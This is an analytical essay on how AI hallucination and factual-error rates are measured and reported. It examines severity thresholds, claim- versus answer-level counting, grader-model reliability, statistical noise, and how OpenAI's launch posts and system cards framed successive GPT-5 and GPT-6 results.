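A developer moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o could report an 11% relative reduction in summaries with unwanted hallucinations, or a 5% increase in summaries with any hallucination. But the percentages correspond to about 61 summaries per model, so the first difference comes from three summaries and the second from two. The result for Claude is more robust, because a benign addition was the worst thing annotators found in 21% of its summaries. Counting those summaries as hallucinated moves Claude from fourth place to seventh. All these rates are far higher than a user would normally see, because Bao and colleagues chose passages on which automatic detectors disagreed.

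### Some issues or significant issues

The largest recent exercise of this kind is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a joint study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU). Each of 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 common questions taken from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and told them to use its own reporting where possible. In all, 271 of their journalists graded 2,709 answers to these questions without knowing which assistant had written them.

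They graded each answer on accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, whether it added opinions of its own, and context. The grades were no issues, some issues or significant issues. For accuracy, "some issues" meant minor inaccuracies that "would not materially mislead the reader", and "significant issues" meant inaccuracies that "could materially mislead" the reader. The change from "would" to "could" sets a fairly low bar for significant issues. A wrong onset time for tarvolin could mislead a patient, even if most patients would keep taking the tablets.

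Of the answers, 45% had at least one significant issue and 81% had an issue of some kind. Both figures include problems other than false claims. The most common significant problem was sourcing, at 31%, and an answer with no direct links to sources counted as having a significant sourcing problem. EBU wrote in its website summary of the study that AI "routinely misrepresents news content", which is a poor description of an accurate answer that lacks links.

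The counts in the appendix make it possible to isolate general factual accuracy, leaving out the separate question about direct quotes:

| Assistant | Significant accuracy issue | Any accuracy issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 14% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 16% | 46% |
| Copilot | 18% | 45% |
| ChatGPT | 20% | 51% |
| All four | 17% | 48% |

Gemini had the lowest share of answers with significant inaccuracies but ranked third when minor ones counted too, while Copilot moved from third to first. On the study's headline measure, which includes sourcing, Gemini was by far the worst, with a significant issue of some type in 76% of its answers. The accuracy gaps are too small to justify choosing an assistant by them, but they show that a ranking means little unless readers know how severe an error must be to count.

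Project teams at each broadcaster also reviewed every issue labelled significant, checking whether the evidence was clear and the label correct, and consulting the journalist where needed. EBU describes no such review for "some issues". Reviewers could easily downgrade a significant issue, but they had few chances to upgrade a serious error that a journalist had labelled too leniently. The 45% may therefore be a little low by the study's own definition.

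The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters, and the share with a significant accuracy issue ranged from 8% to 40%, although all broadcasters used the same core questions and assistants. Each broadcaster's set had only about 120 answers, but chance alone would rarely produce so wide a range. EBU suggests possible causes including the assistants' weaker command of some languages, the sources available in those languages, and differences in how broadcasters applied the scale despite written guidance, videos and worked examples. The study could not separate these causes.

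Journalists also judge errors by their profession's standards. ChatGPT told the BBC that police had reopened a murder investigation after a man's exoneration, when they had begun it while his appeal was under way. The BBC journalist called this "materially inaccurate and materially unfair to Merseyside Police" and thought it would lead to an editorial complaint. But a reader who only wanted to know whether the police were looking for the real killer would still have got the right answer.

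### Comparing two rounds

In a study it ran alone and published in February 2025, the BBC found significant issues in 51% of 362 answers. In the BBC's part of the second study, 37% of 237 answers had significant issues, a relative reduction of 27%. The second study's overall figure of 45% is not directly comparable with the 51% because it covers 22 broadcasters.

Both figures count significant issues, but the EBU notes small differences in the method and in how the key statistics were defined. The BBC also tested mostly paid versions of the assistants in the first round and free ones in the second, which should have made the second round harder. But the organisers had to settle the questions earlier in the second round, so it probably contained fewer fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly.

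The fall from 51% to 37% is probably not due to chance. The fall in significant accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%, could well be chance with samples of this size. Some of the clearer gains had little to do with facts. For example, 25 of the BBC's answers lacked any direct source in the first round, compared with one in the second.

A third round would help, and EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. But Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), published in July, still cited the 45% figure from October 2025. That figure is based on answers from May and June 2025, and the assistants have changed several times since.

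### Grader models

Developers can also have a grader model label the errors, as OpenAI did for GPT-5. The 78% drop it reported in answers with a major error depends entirely on the grader's labels. Where it presents this result, OpenAI does not define "major" or report how often the grader and humans agreed on whether an error was major or minor. It reports only their 75% agreement on whether claims were correct.

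Even the 75% agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how many claims were false. If the humans and the grader had marked claims completely at random, they would have agreed about 75% of the time if each marked 15% of claims as false, but only 50% of the time if each marked half as false. In the second case, 75% would be a respectable result. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and mostly sided with the grader, which is better evidence that the grader works than the percentage is. An inspection by people outside OpenAI would have been stronger evidence.

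Graders have quickly become better at detecting whether a summary contains an inconsistency. In 2024, the best automatic detector that Bao and colleagues tested on FaithBench reached 58% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reported 84% for o3-mini with a new way of prompting. But that figure measures how accurately the model separates consistent summaries from inconsistent ones, and it could be high even if the model were very bad at judging how much an inconsistency matters.

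The best available evidence on rating severity comes from translation. Riley and colleagues tested automatic graders that both found errors and rated their severity. Reviewers changed 23% to 28% of the errors the graders had marked, about twice the rate for errors marked by another person. The graders' bigger weakness was missing errors, as the human annotators found 2.7 times as many. These graders used GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which are now very old models, and checking a fact on the web is a different task from judging a translation. The results also don't show whether graders tend to overstate or understate severity.

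The effect on the reported gain depends on whether the grader overstates or understates severity. If an old model makes 100 major errors and 400 minor ones, and a new model makes 20 major errors and 300 minor ones, the true relative reduction in major errors is 80%. A grader that mistakes one minor error in ten for a major one will count 140 major errors for the old model and 50 for the new, a reduction of only 64%. A grader that mistakes half of each model's major errors for minor ones will count 50 and 10, which is still a reduction of 80%. But if the new model writes more smoothly and the grader is more lenient with smooth writing, the reported gain will be too large.

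Checking for this wouldn't be difficult. A developer could have several people independently label a sample of errors from both models, without telling them which model made each error. It could then publish how often the grader agreed with them and whether, when it disagreed, it rated errors as more or less severe. The test could borrow from the written scales clinicians already use to rate harm.

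### The case against severity labels

Severity may be too subjective to report. Two honest people can disagree about whether an error in tarvolin's onset time is minor or major, and a developer grading its own model has an incentive to call its errors minor. A plain count of false claims at least avoids arguments about severity. The FaithBench annotators agreed less when they had to sort the doubtful cases, and Freitag and colleagues dropped the critical level largely for this reason.

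A plain count of errors also involves a judgment about severity, because it treats every error as equally important. Hardly anyone would defend that as a written rule. Counting is subjective too. In translation, people disagreed more about which errors were present than about how to label them. If disagreement were a reason not to publish severity labels, it would rule out publishing error counts as well.

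The objection does apply to a severity figure published alone. A developer who reports only major errors, without defining them, hides the most debatable step, which is deciding which errors count as major. Small samples make the problem worse. Freitag and colleagues estimated that ranking translation systems reliably required about 950 rated segments per system for English to German and 3,700 for Chinese to English. They also found that comparisons are more accurate when the same people rate the same passages from each system, since a harsh annotator then rates every system harshly.

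Publishing the number of errors at each severity level would answer most of the objection. Freitag and colleagues saw a list of labelled errors as data others could use to calculate scores for their own purposes. A hospital, for example, could weight dosing errors more heavily than a newspaper would. The EBU study partly allows this because it published how many answers had some issues and how many had significant ones. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5 do not, because they use different severity thresholds for claims and answers, so readers cannot subtract one figure from the other to find out how the number of minor errors changed.

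## How the threshold and the unit of counting change the gain

OpenAI's GPT-5 figures do not include the change in the number of minor errors, but they contain enough information to estimate it. The estimate helps explain why OpenAI could report gains of both 65% and 78% for the same pair of models. The 78% figure could be higher because it counts answers instead of claims, or because it leaves out minor errors.

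### The chart

The figures come from a test on prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations, with web search on. OpenAI's chart gives three numbers for each of four models. Two of the models are new. The fast one, gpt-5-main, replaced GPT-4o, and the slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, replaced o3.

| Model | Claims with any error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
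| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| Relative reduction | 26% | 44% | |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| Relative reduction | 65% | 78% | |

The two error measures differ in both unit and severity, so the gap between 26% and 44% mixes two effects.

Mixing severity thresholds also makes errors look rarer than they are. For gpt-5-thinking, the claim-level error rate is 4.5% and the response-level rate is 4.8%. OpenAI noted when it launched GPT-5.2 that claim-level rates are far lower than response-level rates because most responses contain many claims. The rates are close here only because minor errors count towards the claim-level rate but not the response-level rate.

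Reductions counted by claim are easy to confuse with reductions counted by answer. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-5 Is Here* gave the reduction for gpt-5-main as "26% smaller than GPT-4o (11.6% vs 20.6%)", but the 26% is counted by claim, while the figures in brackets are counted by answer and amount to a 44% reduction.

### Errors per answer

The first step in separating the two effects is to work out how many errors an average answer contains. If 12.9% of GPT-4o's claims are false, the other 87.1% are correct, and those come to 6.8 claims per answer. In general:

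errors per answer = correct claims per answer × error rate ÷ (1 − error rate)

GPT-4o made 6.8 × 0.129 ÷ 0.871, or 1.01, errors per answer. The same calculation gives 0.63 for gpt-5-main, which is 38% lower. Errors per answer fell by 70% from o3 to gpt-5-thinking, from 1.12 to 0.34. The calculation assumes that the grader marked every claim as either correct or incorrect.

These reductions are larger than the 26% and 65% for claims because the new models also make fewer claims. An average answer from gpt-5-main contains about 6.5 claims, compared with 7.8 for GPT-4o. It therefore has 38% fewer errors, but also 13% fewer correct claims. Error counts don't show whether the missing claims were padding or included something the user needed, such as the warning that grapefruit juice makes tarvolin stronger.

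Shorter answers may also have a lower error rate. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths. The share of unsupported claims was 5.5% at about 100 words, 7.8% at 200 and 9.5% at 500. If the same pattern held in ordinary conversations, cutting an answer's claims by 16%, as gpt-5-main did, would lower the error rate by between 4% and 9%, so most of the 26% reduction would have to come from something else.

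### Answers with any error

The next step is to estimate how many answers contain an error of any severity, which OpenAI did not publish. The simplest assumption is that errors fall independently, so that one error in an answer makes another neither more nor less likely. The number of errors per answer then follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution, and:

share of answers with at least one error = 1 − e^(−errors per answer)

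Here e is the constant 2.718. With 1.01 errors per answer, about 63% of GPT-4o's answers would contain at least one error. In the table, these estimates appear between the two measures that OpenAI published.

| Measure | GPT-4o to gpt-5-main | o3 to gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with any error (published) | 12.9% to 9.6%: down 26% | 12.7% to 4.5%: down 65% |
| Errors per answer (calculated) | 1.01 to 0.63: down 38% | 1.12 to 0.34: down 70% |
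| Answers with any error (calculated, if errors are independent) | 63% to 47%: down 27% | 67% to 29%: down 57% |
| Answers with a major error (published) | 20.6% to 11.6%: down 44% | 22.0% to 4.8%: down 78% |

Changing the unit while keeping the threshold the same (first row to third) makes almost no difference to the gain for gpt-5-main and makes it smaller for gpt-5-thinking. Raising the threshold while keeping the unit the same (third row to fourth) adds 17 points to the gain for gpt-5-main and 21 for gpt-5-thinking. If the assumption is roughly right, the answer-level figures are higher entirely because they leave out minor errors.

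In the system card, OpenAI describes the 44% and 78% it measured as reductions in answers with a major error. *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI's launch post, rounded these figures to 45% and 80% and left out the word "major", describing the new model's answers as that much less likely to "contain a factual error". Fortune (2025) repeated the claim in that form. Read literally, the claim describes the third row of the table, where the estimated reductions are smaller, at 27% and 57%.

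### Errors that come in groups

Errors in real answers are not independent. The effect on the estimates depends on why they cluster, and this exact relationship helps to explain it:

share of faulty answers = errors per answer ÷ errors per faulty answer

If faulty answers contain the same number of errors on average in the old and new models, the share of faulty answers falls by the same percentages as errors per answer, 38% and 70%. If errors always come in pairs because one wrong belief produces two false claims, the estimated reductions in the share of faulty answers rise from 27% and 57% to 32% and 64%.

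Clustering can also lower the estimates. Suppose all the errors fall on the harder half of the questions and are independent within that half. Where the old model made several errors on a question, the new model can make far fewer and still leave one, so the answer remains faulty. Under this assumption, the reductions would be only 18% and 45%.

Zhao and colleagues found little sign that one error leads to another. In GPT-4o's biographies, the correlation between errors in neighbouring claims was about 0.1. When they changed correct facts in the first sentence to false ones and had the model continue, accuracy dropped by half a percentage point in the second sentence but was slightly higher across all later sentences than before the change. However, their correlation compares each claim with the average for its own answer, so it leaves out any clustering caused by some questions being harder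 than others.

Effects were stronger in other experiments. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025), a run of errors lowered a model's accuracy on the next fact. In Chakrabarti's *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026), an unsupported claim made the next claim 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported in the smallest Qwen3 model, and 1.71 times as likely in one about thirteen times larger.

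Clustering alone could explain the published 44% only if faulty answers from gpt-5-main contained about 10% more errors each than those from GPT-4o. It could explain the 78% only if faulty answers from gpt-5-thinking contained 39% more errors each than those from o3. The first is conceivable given Chakrabarti's result, if larger models' errors cluster more and gpt-5-main is the larger model. The second is hard to believe of a model that makes 70% fewer errors. The threshold very probably explains most of the difference for gpt-5-thinking, and probably does for gpt-5-main.

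### Giving major errors more weight

A threshold is a crude way to take severity into account, because it gives minor errors no weight at all. A severity weight lets them count for something. Let M be the number of major errors per answer and m the number of minor ones, with 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one. If a major error counts w times as much as a minor one, then:

R(w) = 1 − (w × M1 + m1) ÷ (w × M0 + m0)

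R(w) is the weighted relative reduction. It always lies between the reduction in minor errors and the reduction in major errors, because the formula can be rearranged into an average of those two:

R(w) = (w × M0 × major reduction + m0 × minor reduction) ÷ (w × M0 + m0)

Raising w moves the result towards the major reduction, but never past it.

OpenAI did not publish M or m, but we can estimate them using the independence assumption. If 20.6% of GPT-4o's answers contain a major error, it averages −ln(1 − 0.206) ≈ 0.23 major errors per answer, which leaves 0.78 minor ones. The other estimates are 0.12 major and 0.50 minor errors per answer for gpt-5-main, 0.25 and 0.87 for o3, and 0.05 and 0.29 for gpt-5-thinking.

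| How much a major error counts | gpt-5-main | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (minor errors only) | 35% | 67% |
| The same as a minor error | 38% | 70% |
| 5 times as much | 42% | 75% |
| 10 times as much | 44% | 77% |
| Minor errors ignored | 47% | 80% |

The choice of weight has little effect on the gain. Five to one, the ratio most often used for machine translation, gives reductions in weighted errors of 42% and 75%, and doubling the ratio adds two percentage points to each. If these estimates of M and m are right, gpt-5-main cut weighted errors by between 35% and 47%, whichever weight is used.

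The range also stays similar under some changes to the assumption. If no answer contained more than one major error, it would run from 36% to 44% for gpt-5-main and from 68% to 78% for gpt-5-thinking. Adding a third level of severity could move the result well outside the range. The formula treats all major errors alike, so a tenfold overdose counts the same as a wrong onset time that the grader happened to label major. If the rarest and worst errors had become more common while other major errors fell, a scheme that gave the worst errors enough weight could produce a gain far below 35%, or even a loss.

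### When a gain becomes a loss

With two levels, a change of weight can turn a gain into a loss only if one kind of error became less common and the other more common. If both improved, every weight gives a gain. If they moved in opposite directions, the result is zero at:

w* = (m1 − m0) ÷ (M0 − M1)

A new version of the tarvolin chatbot might be better at doses but mention more dates, some of them wrong. Suppose that in 100 answers, the old version makes 10 major errors and 40 minor ones, while the new version makes 4 major and 64 minor. The new version makes 24 more minor errors and 6 fewer major ones, so w* is 24 ÷ 6, or 4.

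If all errors count equally, the total rises from 50 to 68, and the new version is 36% worse. If a major error counts four times as much as a minor one, both versions score 80. If it counts ten times as much, the total falls from 140 to 104, and the new version is 26% better. The developer could truthfully announce any of these results. A reader who knows that the break-even weight, w*, is 4 only has to decide whether a wrong dose is more than four times as bad as a wrong date, which most patients would find easy.

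GPT-5 probably isn't such a case. For minor errors to have increased between GPT-4o and gpt-5-main, GPT-4o's answers with a major error would need to have averaged at least 2.4 major errors each, even if gpt-5-main's averaged just one. For o3, the average would need to have been at least 3.8.

### Noise

The calculations so far treat the chart's percentages as exact, but those percentages come from a sample of prompts. OpenAI doesn't give the sample size for this test or any error bars. If it used 1,000 answers per model, the drop from 22.0% to 4.8% would be much too large to be chance, but the 95% confidence interval for the size of the reduction would run from 71% to 84%. For gpt-5-main, the interval around the 44% reduction would run from 31% to 54%. That uncertainty is wider than the range that different weights produced.

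Smaller differences are hard to distinguish from chance. If another model made a major error in 58 of its 1,000 answers (5.8%), compared with gpt-5-thinking's 48, the difference would be one percentage point. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary from sample to sample, would also be about one percentage point. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in three. A developer would need about 7,900 answers per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. *evalci* (2026) describes a free software library that does this kind of calculation.

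Reductions in errors are harder to detect at higher severity thresholds because severe errors are rarer. About 200 answers per model are enough to detect a fall from 20% to 10%, but detecting a fall from 0.1% to 0.05%, which is also a halving, takes about 47,000. A developer with a few hundred prompts therefore cannot tell whether potentially fatal errors have become less common.

Small samples also make the usual error bars unreliable. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against basing error bars on the central limit theorem when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. In a sample of 200 answers, gpt-5-thinking would have about ten with a major error, so the result would change visibly if the grader judged one or two answers differently.

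Asking both models the same questions and comparing their answers one question at a time can help a great deal. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula:

standard error = √(variance of the differences ÷ number of questions)

The variance is smaller if the models tend to fail on the same questions. For example, if the models with 48 and 58 faulty answers both failed on the same 45 questions, only 16 questions would separate them, with 13 favouring gpt-5-thinking and three favouring the other model. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in 50. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives an example in which an unpaired difference has to reach 11 points to be statistically significant, with 164 questions and models that get about half of them right. Readers can't do a paired comparison from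 the totals in OpenAI's chart, because the totals don't show how many questions both models failed on.

Claim-level rates look more precise than they are. A thousand answers from gpt-5-thinking contain about 7,500 claims, but claims in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together, so they carry less information than 7,500 separate questions. If the correlation between any two claims in an answer were 0.1, the true standard error would be nearly 30% larger than one calculated as if the claims were independent. Evaluators overlook other sources of noise too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Messing (2026), which found that reported standard errors are typically 40% to 60% too small.

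### Minor errors that the grader calls major

More data would not correct a grader model that confuses minor errors with major ones. Suppose that the grader behind the chart labelled a tenth of all minor errors as major. Removing those mistakes, again with the independence assumption, gives the true share of answers with a major error:

| | GPT-4o to gpt-5-main | o3 to gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
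| As published | 20.6% to 11.6%: down 44% | 22.0% to 4.8%: down 78% |
| If the grader did this for both models | 13.4% to 6.5%: down 52% | 14.1% to 1.7%: down 88% |
| If it did this only for the old model | 13.4% to 11.6%: down 14% | 14.1% to 4.8%: down 66% |

A grader that is equally harsh on both models makes the gain look too small. Because gpt-5-thinking makes about six minor errors for every major one, grading even a small share of the minor errors as major greatly inflates the major-error rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reports the same difficulty in estimating how much of the content viewed on an online platform breaks its rules. When violations are rare, false alarms outnumber missed cases and push the measured rate up.

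The last row is more worrying because most of gpt-5-main's gain disappears if the grader was harsh only on the older model. Nothing in the card suggests that this happened, but it can't be ruled out because OpenAI reported no check of the grader's severity labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) warn in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that some reported improvements may come from such grading errors instead of better models.

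They recommend a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests. Applied to major errors, it is:

true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

The detection rate is the share of answers with a major error that the grader flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of other answers that it wrongly flags. If these rates were 90% and 3%, the true share of o3's answers with a major error would be 21.8%, almost exactly as published. For gpt-5-thinking, the true share would be 2.1%, less than half the published rate, and most of the flagged answers would be false alarms.

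A developer can estimate both rates by having people label a sample of answers, but the sample must be large if errors are rare. In an example from Lee and colleagues, 200 labelled answers leave an uncertainty range of about ten points, which would be too wide to be useful for a rate of 4.8%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that corrected comparisons become unreliable when the grader is weak or judges one model better than the other. People therefore need to label answers from both models.

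### The numbers that would settle it

A developer could let readers apply their own weights by publishing six counts for each model: answers, claims, minor errors, major errors, answers with at least one error, and answers with at least one major error. Readers can calculate R(w) from just the numbers of minor and major errors, each divided by the number of answers. They can use the last two counts to see how much errors cluster, and the number of answers to estimate roughly how much noise to expect.

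Two more tables would address the remaining doubts. One would show how many questions both models got wrong, how many only the old one got wrong, and how many only the new one got wrong. The other would compare the grader's labels with human labels, separately for each model.

If OpenAI had published one more percentage per model, the share of claims that contain a major error, readers could have found M and m for the weighted calculation directly instead of estimating them. Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, again reported the share of claims with any error and the share of answers with a major error.

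## What AI developers have counted as an error since 2025

After the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI stopped singling out major errors. From March 2026 it counted every answer with a factual error, however small. It also moved most of its testing from ordinary conversations to harder questions, such as those earlier models had got wrong and those about medicine, law and money.

The table lists what OpenAI counted as an error in its launch posts and system cards from August 2025 to September 2026. Each gain is a relative reduction in errors compared with an earlier OpenAI model.

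| Release | Prompt set | Unit | Errors counted | Claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | ordinary conversations | claims; answers | any; major | 65%; 78% |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | ordinary conversations | claims; answers | any; major | card: "on par with (or slightly better)"; post: 30% by answers |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | high-stakes; user-flagged | not stated | not stated | 26.8%; 22.5% |
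| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | user-flagged | claims; answers | any | 33%; 18% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | user-flagged | claims; answers | any | 23%; 3% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | fact-heavy; user-flagged; high-stakes | claims; answers | any | by claims: 52.5% on high-stakes, 37.3% on user-flagged |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | user-flagged | answers | any; repeats of the flagged error | "slightly fewer"; "significantly less often" |
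| GPT-5.6 update, August 2026 | fact-heavy; user-flagged; high-stakes | claims; answers | any | roughly 60% on each set |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | user-flagged | answers | any; repeats of the flagged error | "substantially fewer"; "significantly less likely" |

The GPT-5 figures are for the reasoning model, the GPT-5.3 Instant figures are for answers with web search, and the August figure is for GPT-5.6 Sol, the larger of two updated models.

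### From major errors to any error

OpenAI used the new threshold in its launch post for GPT-5.4, reporting that the model's full answers were 18% less likely than GPT-5.2's to contain "any errors". Two months later, it described its measures for GPT-5.5 Instant in almost the same sentence as in the GPT-5.2 card, but left out the word "major". It did not explain the change there or where it described the tests for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

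The change probably made OpenAI's answer-level gains look smaller. For GPT-5, the estimated reductions in answers with any error were much smaller than the published reductions in answers with a major error. The grader model also no longer has to judge severity, and OpenAI had not reported how well it did so. But the new figures don't distinguish errors by severity, so they cannot show whether dangerous errors have become rarer.

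The change also makes it impossible to calculate total progress over several releases. If GPT-5.2 had 30% fewer faulty answers than GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.4 had 18% fewer than GPT-5.2, the combined reduction would be 43%, but only if both figures describe the same kind of error on the same kind of question. OpenAI changed the prompt set between those two releases, and probably the threshold too.

### Launch posts and system cards

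A launch post usually reaches more people than a system card, and the two don't always give the same impression. For example, OpenAI left out the word "major" in its launch post for GPT-5.

Something similar probably happened with GPT-5.2. In the launch post, OpenAI reported that "responses with errors" were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1. In the system card, published the same day, it described the new model as "on par with" its predecessors "(or slightly better)".

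Both descriptions may come from nearly the same data. An appendix to the post gives the share of answers without errors as 91.2% for GPT-5.1 and 93.9% for GPT-5.2, so the share with errors fell from 8.8% to 6.1%. According to the news site Aigazine, which reported the values in the card's charts, the share with at least one major error fell from 8.8% to 5.8%. The identical starting point suggests that the post also counted only major errors but left out the word "major", though the match could be a coincidence and the GPT-5.2 figures differ slightly. Either way, the fall is about three percentage points, a relative reduction of nearly a third that appears on a chart as two bars of similar height.

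The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. According to Aigazine's figures, 7.3% of gpt-5-thinking's answers had a major error, and the rate was higher for its successor, GPT-5.1. GPT-5.2 therefore cut the rate by 34% compared with GPT-5.1, but by only 21% compared with gpt-5-thinking. The post compares GPT-5.2's factuality only with GPT-5.1's.

Web search made an even bigger difference. The 30% applies to answers with search turned on. Without search, the share of answers with errors fell from 12.7% to 12.0%, according to the appendix, a relative reduction of about 6%. If OpenAI tested 1,000 answers per model, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time, so "on par" is the better description for someone who uses the model without search.

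The figures for GPT-5.3 Instant follow the same pattern:

| Prompt set | Gain with web search | Gain without |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 26.8% | 19.7% |
| User-flagged | 22.5% | 9.6% |

Part of the improvement in both models therefore probably came from using search results better. This helps people who search, but it is weak evidence about what the models know or how readily they guess.

The GPT-5.3 Instant figures are hard to interpret for other reasons too. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), gives them as reductions in "hallucination rates" compared with "prior models". It doesn't state whether the rates count claims or answers, whether they include minor errors, or which prior models it means. A reader would normally look for these details in the system card, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) is three pages long and has no section on factual errors. The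 safety evaluations in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) don't test for factual errors either, so that model's gains of 33% and 18% rest on its launch post.

By contrast, OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5.5, *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), makes no claim about error rates. The gains of 23% counted by claim and 3% counted by answer appear only in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). Someone who read only the launch posts would have seen gains of 33% and 18% in March and 52.5% in May, but not the 3% in April.

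### How a gain of 23% became 3%

OpenAI says GPT-5.5's two figures differ because the model tends to make more factual claims per answer than GPT-5.4. An answer with more claims has more chances to contain an error, even if each claim is more reliable.

We can estimate how many more claims this would take. If each claim is 23% less likely to be false, then:

change in errors per answer = 0.77 × change in claims per answer

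If errors are independent, as the earlier estimates for GPT-5 assumed, and at most 80% of GPT-5.4's answers were faulty, a 3% fall in faulty answers means that errors per answer fell by 3% to 7%. GPT-5.5 would then have made 20% to 26% more claims per answer than GPT-5.4.

Suppose 100 answers from GPT-5.4 contain 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. With 24% more claims and a lower error rate, 100 answers from GPT-5.5 would contain 1,240 claims, of which about 95 are false. Users would get almost as many errors as before, along with about 245 more correct claims.

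Whether that is a large improvement depends on how useful the extra claims are. If they are padding, only the 3% matters. In the same card, OpenAI adjusts its health scores for answer length because long answers can raise them artificially. It does not adjust the claim-level error rate, although length can distort that too.

OpenAI's wording of the 23% is also ambiguous. It wrote that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% "more likely to be factually correct", whereas it had described GPT-5.4's claims as 33% "less likely to be false", which is a different quantity. If 70% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, a literal 23% increase would bring GPT-5.5 to 86%. The share of false claims would fall from 30% to 14%, a relative reduction of 54%.

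The literal reading, that the share of correct claims rose by 23%, is unlikely. At least 19% of GPT-5.4's claims would have to be false, or the increase would take the share of correct claims above 100%. In the example with 70% correct, GPT-5.5 would also have to make about twice as many claims per answer for the share of faulty answers to fall by only 3%. On OpenAI's health tests, its answers were 2% longer than GPT-5.4's on one set of questions and about 15% longer on another. OpenAI most likely meant that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% less likely to be false, but a report that repeats the card's wording can lead readers to overestimate or underestimate the gain, depending on how they interpret it.

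GPT-5.4 improved by 33% when errors are counted by claim, but by 18% when they are counted by answer. This gap could also come from longer answers or from errors clustering on hard questions. Readers cannot tell which without the number of claims per answer.

### How the choice of questions stands in for severity

A developer can make the errors it counts more serious, on average, by choosing questions where mistakes tend to matter, without grading any error for severity. OpenAI's high-stakes set does this. The approach is reasonable because a false claim about a medicine or a tax deadline is usually more harmful than one about a film, and the grader model does not have to infer who will read the answer.

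But not every false claim about a high-stakes topic is dangerous. Suppose GPT-5.3 Instant made 200 false claims on the high-stakes set and 40 of them were dangerous. A 52.5% reduction, the figure OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5 Instant, would leave 95 false claims, whichever errors the new model corrected. Of those 95, 19 would be dangerous if it corrected dangerous and harmless errors at the same rate, and 40 would be if it corrected only harmless ones.

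The gain on user-flagged conversations was 37.3%. OpenAI wrote that the largest gains were in areas "where accuracy matters most". The figures support this claim if "areas" means topics, but they don't show that the worst errors fell faster than trivial ones, because neither figure separates the two.

The choice among these prompt sets can double the reported improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the August update, reports that the smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reduced factual error rates by over 60% on the high-stakes set but by only about 30% on the other two. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol improved by about 60% on all three. The high-stakes result alone would suggest that the two models had improved about equally.

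The launch post describes the 52.5% reduction as "fewer hallucinated claims", which sounds like a count of errors, while the system card measures the percentage of claims that are false. These measures give different results if the answers changed in length. The post describes GPT-5.5 Instant's answers as tighter than before, but they were 6% to 21% longer on OpenAI's four health tests. If the high-stakes answers contained 20% more claims, a 52.5% lower error rate would mean only 43% fewer false claims per answer.

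User-flagged conversations contain a different selection of errors, because users report only errors they notice and care about. This excludes many trivial mistakes. OpenAI described these conversations as cases where factual problems were "harming the user experience".

Flagging misses errors that users can't detect. A user will notice the wrong opening hours for a shop they visit every week. A patient who has never heard of tarvolin has no reason to question an incorrect dose of 50 mg, and may not connect a later fall with the chatbot's answer. A pharmacist would catch the error but has less need to ask. Flagged conversations therefore probably include too many errors that are easy to check and too few that mislead people completely, which are often more dangerous.

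The flag also affects only which conversations are chosen. When a new model answers the same question, the grader counts any error in its answer, including trivial ones that no user would have reported.

### Repeating an error that a user flagged

In July 2026, OpenAI added a measure of how often a model repeats the specific error that a user had flagged. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports this alongside how often the model makes any factual error. OpenAI used the same two measures for GPT-6 Astra in September.

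Of the measures in the table since GPT-5.2, this one comes closest to a human judgment of severity, because a person thought each error was worth reporting. But a lower rate of repetition can mean that a model makes different errors rather than fewer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol repeated flagged errors "significantly less often" than GPT-5.5 but made only "slightly fewer" errors overall.

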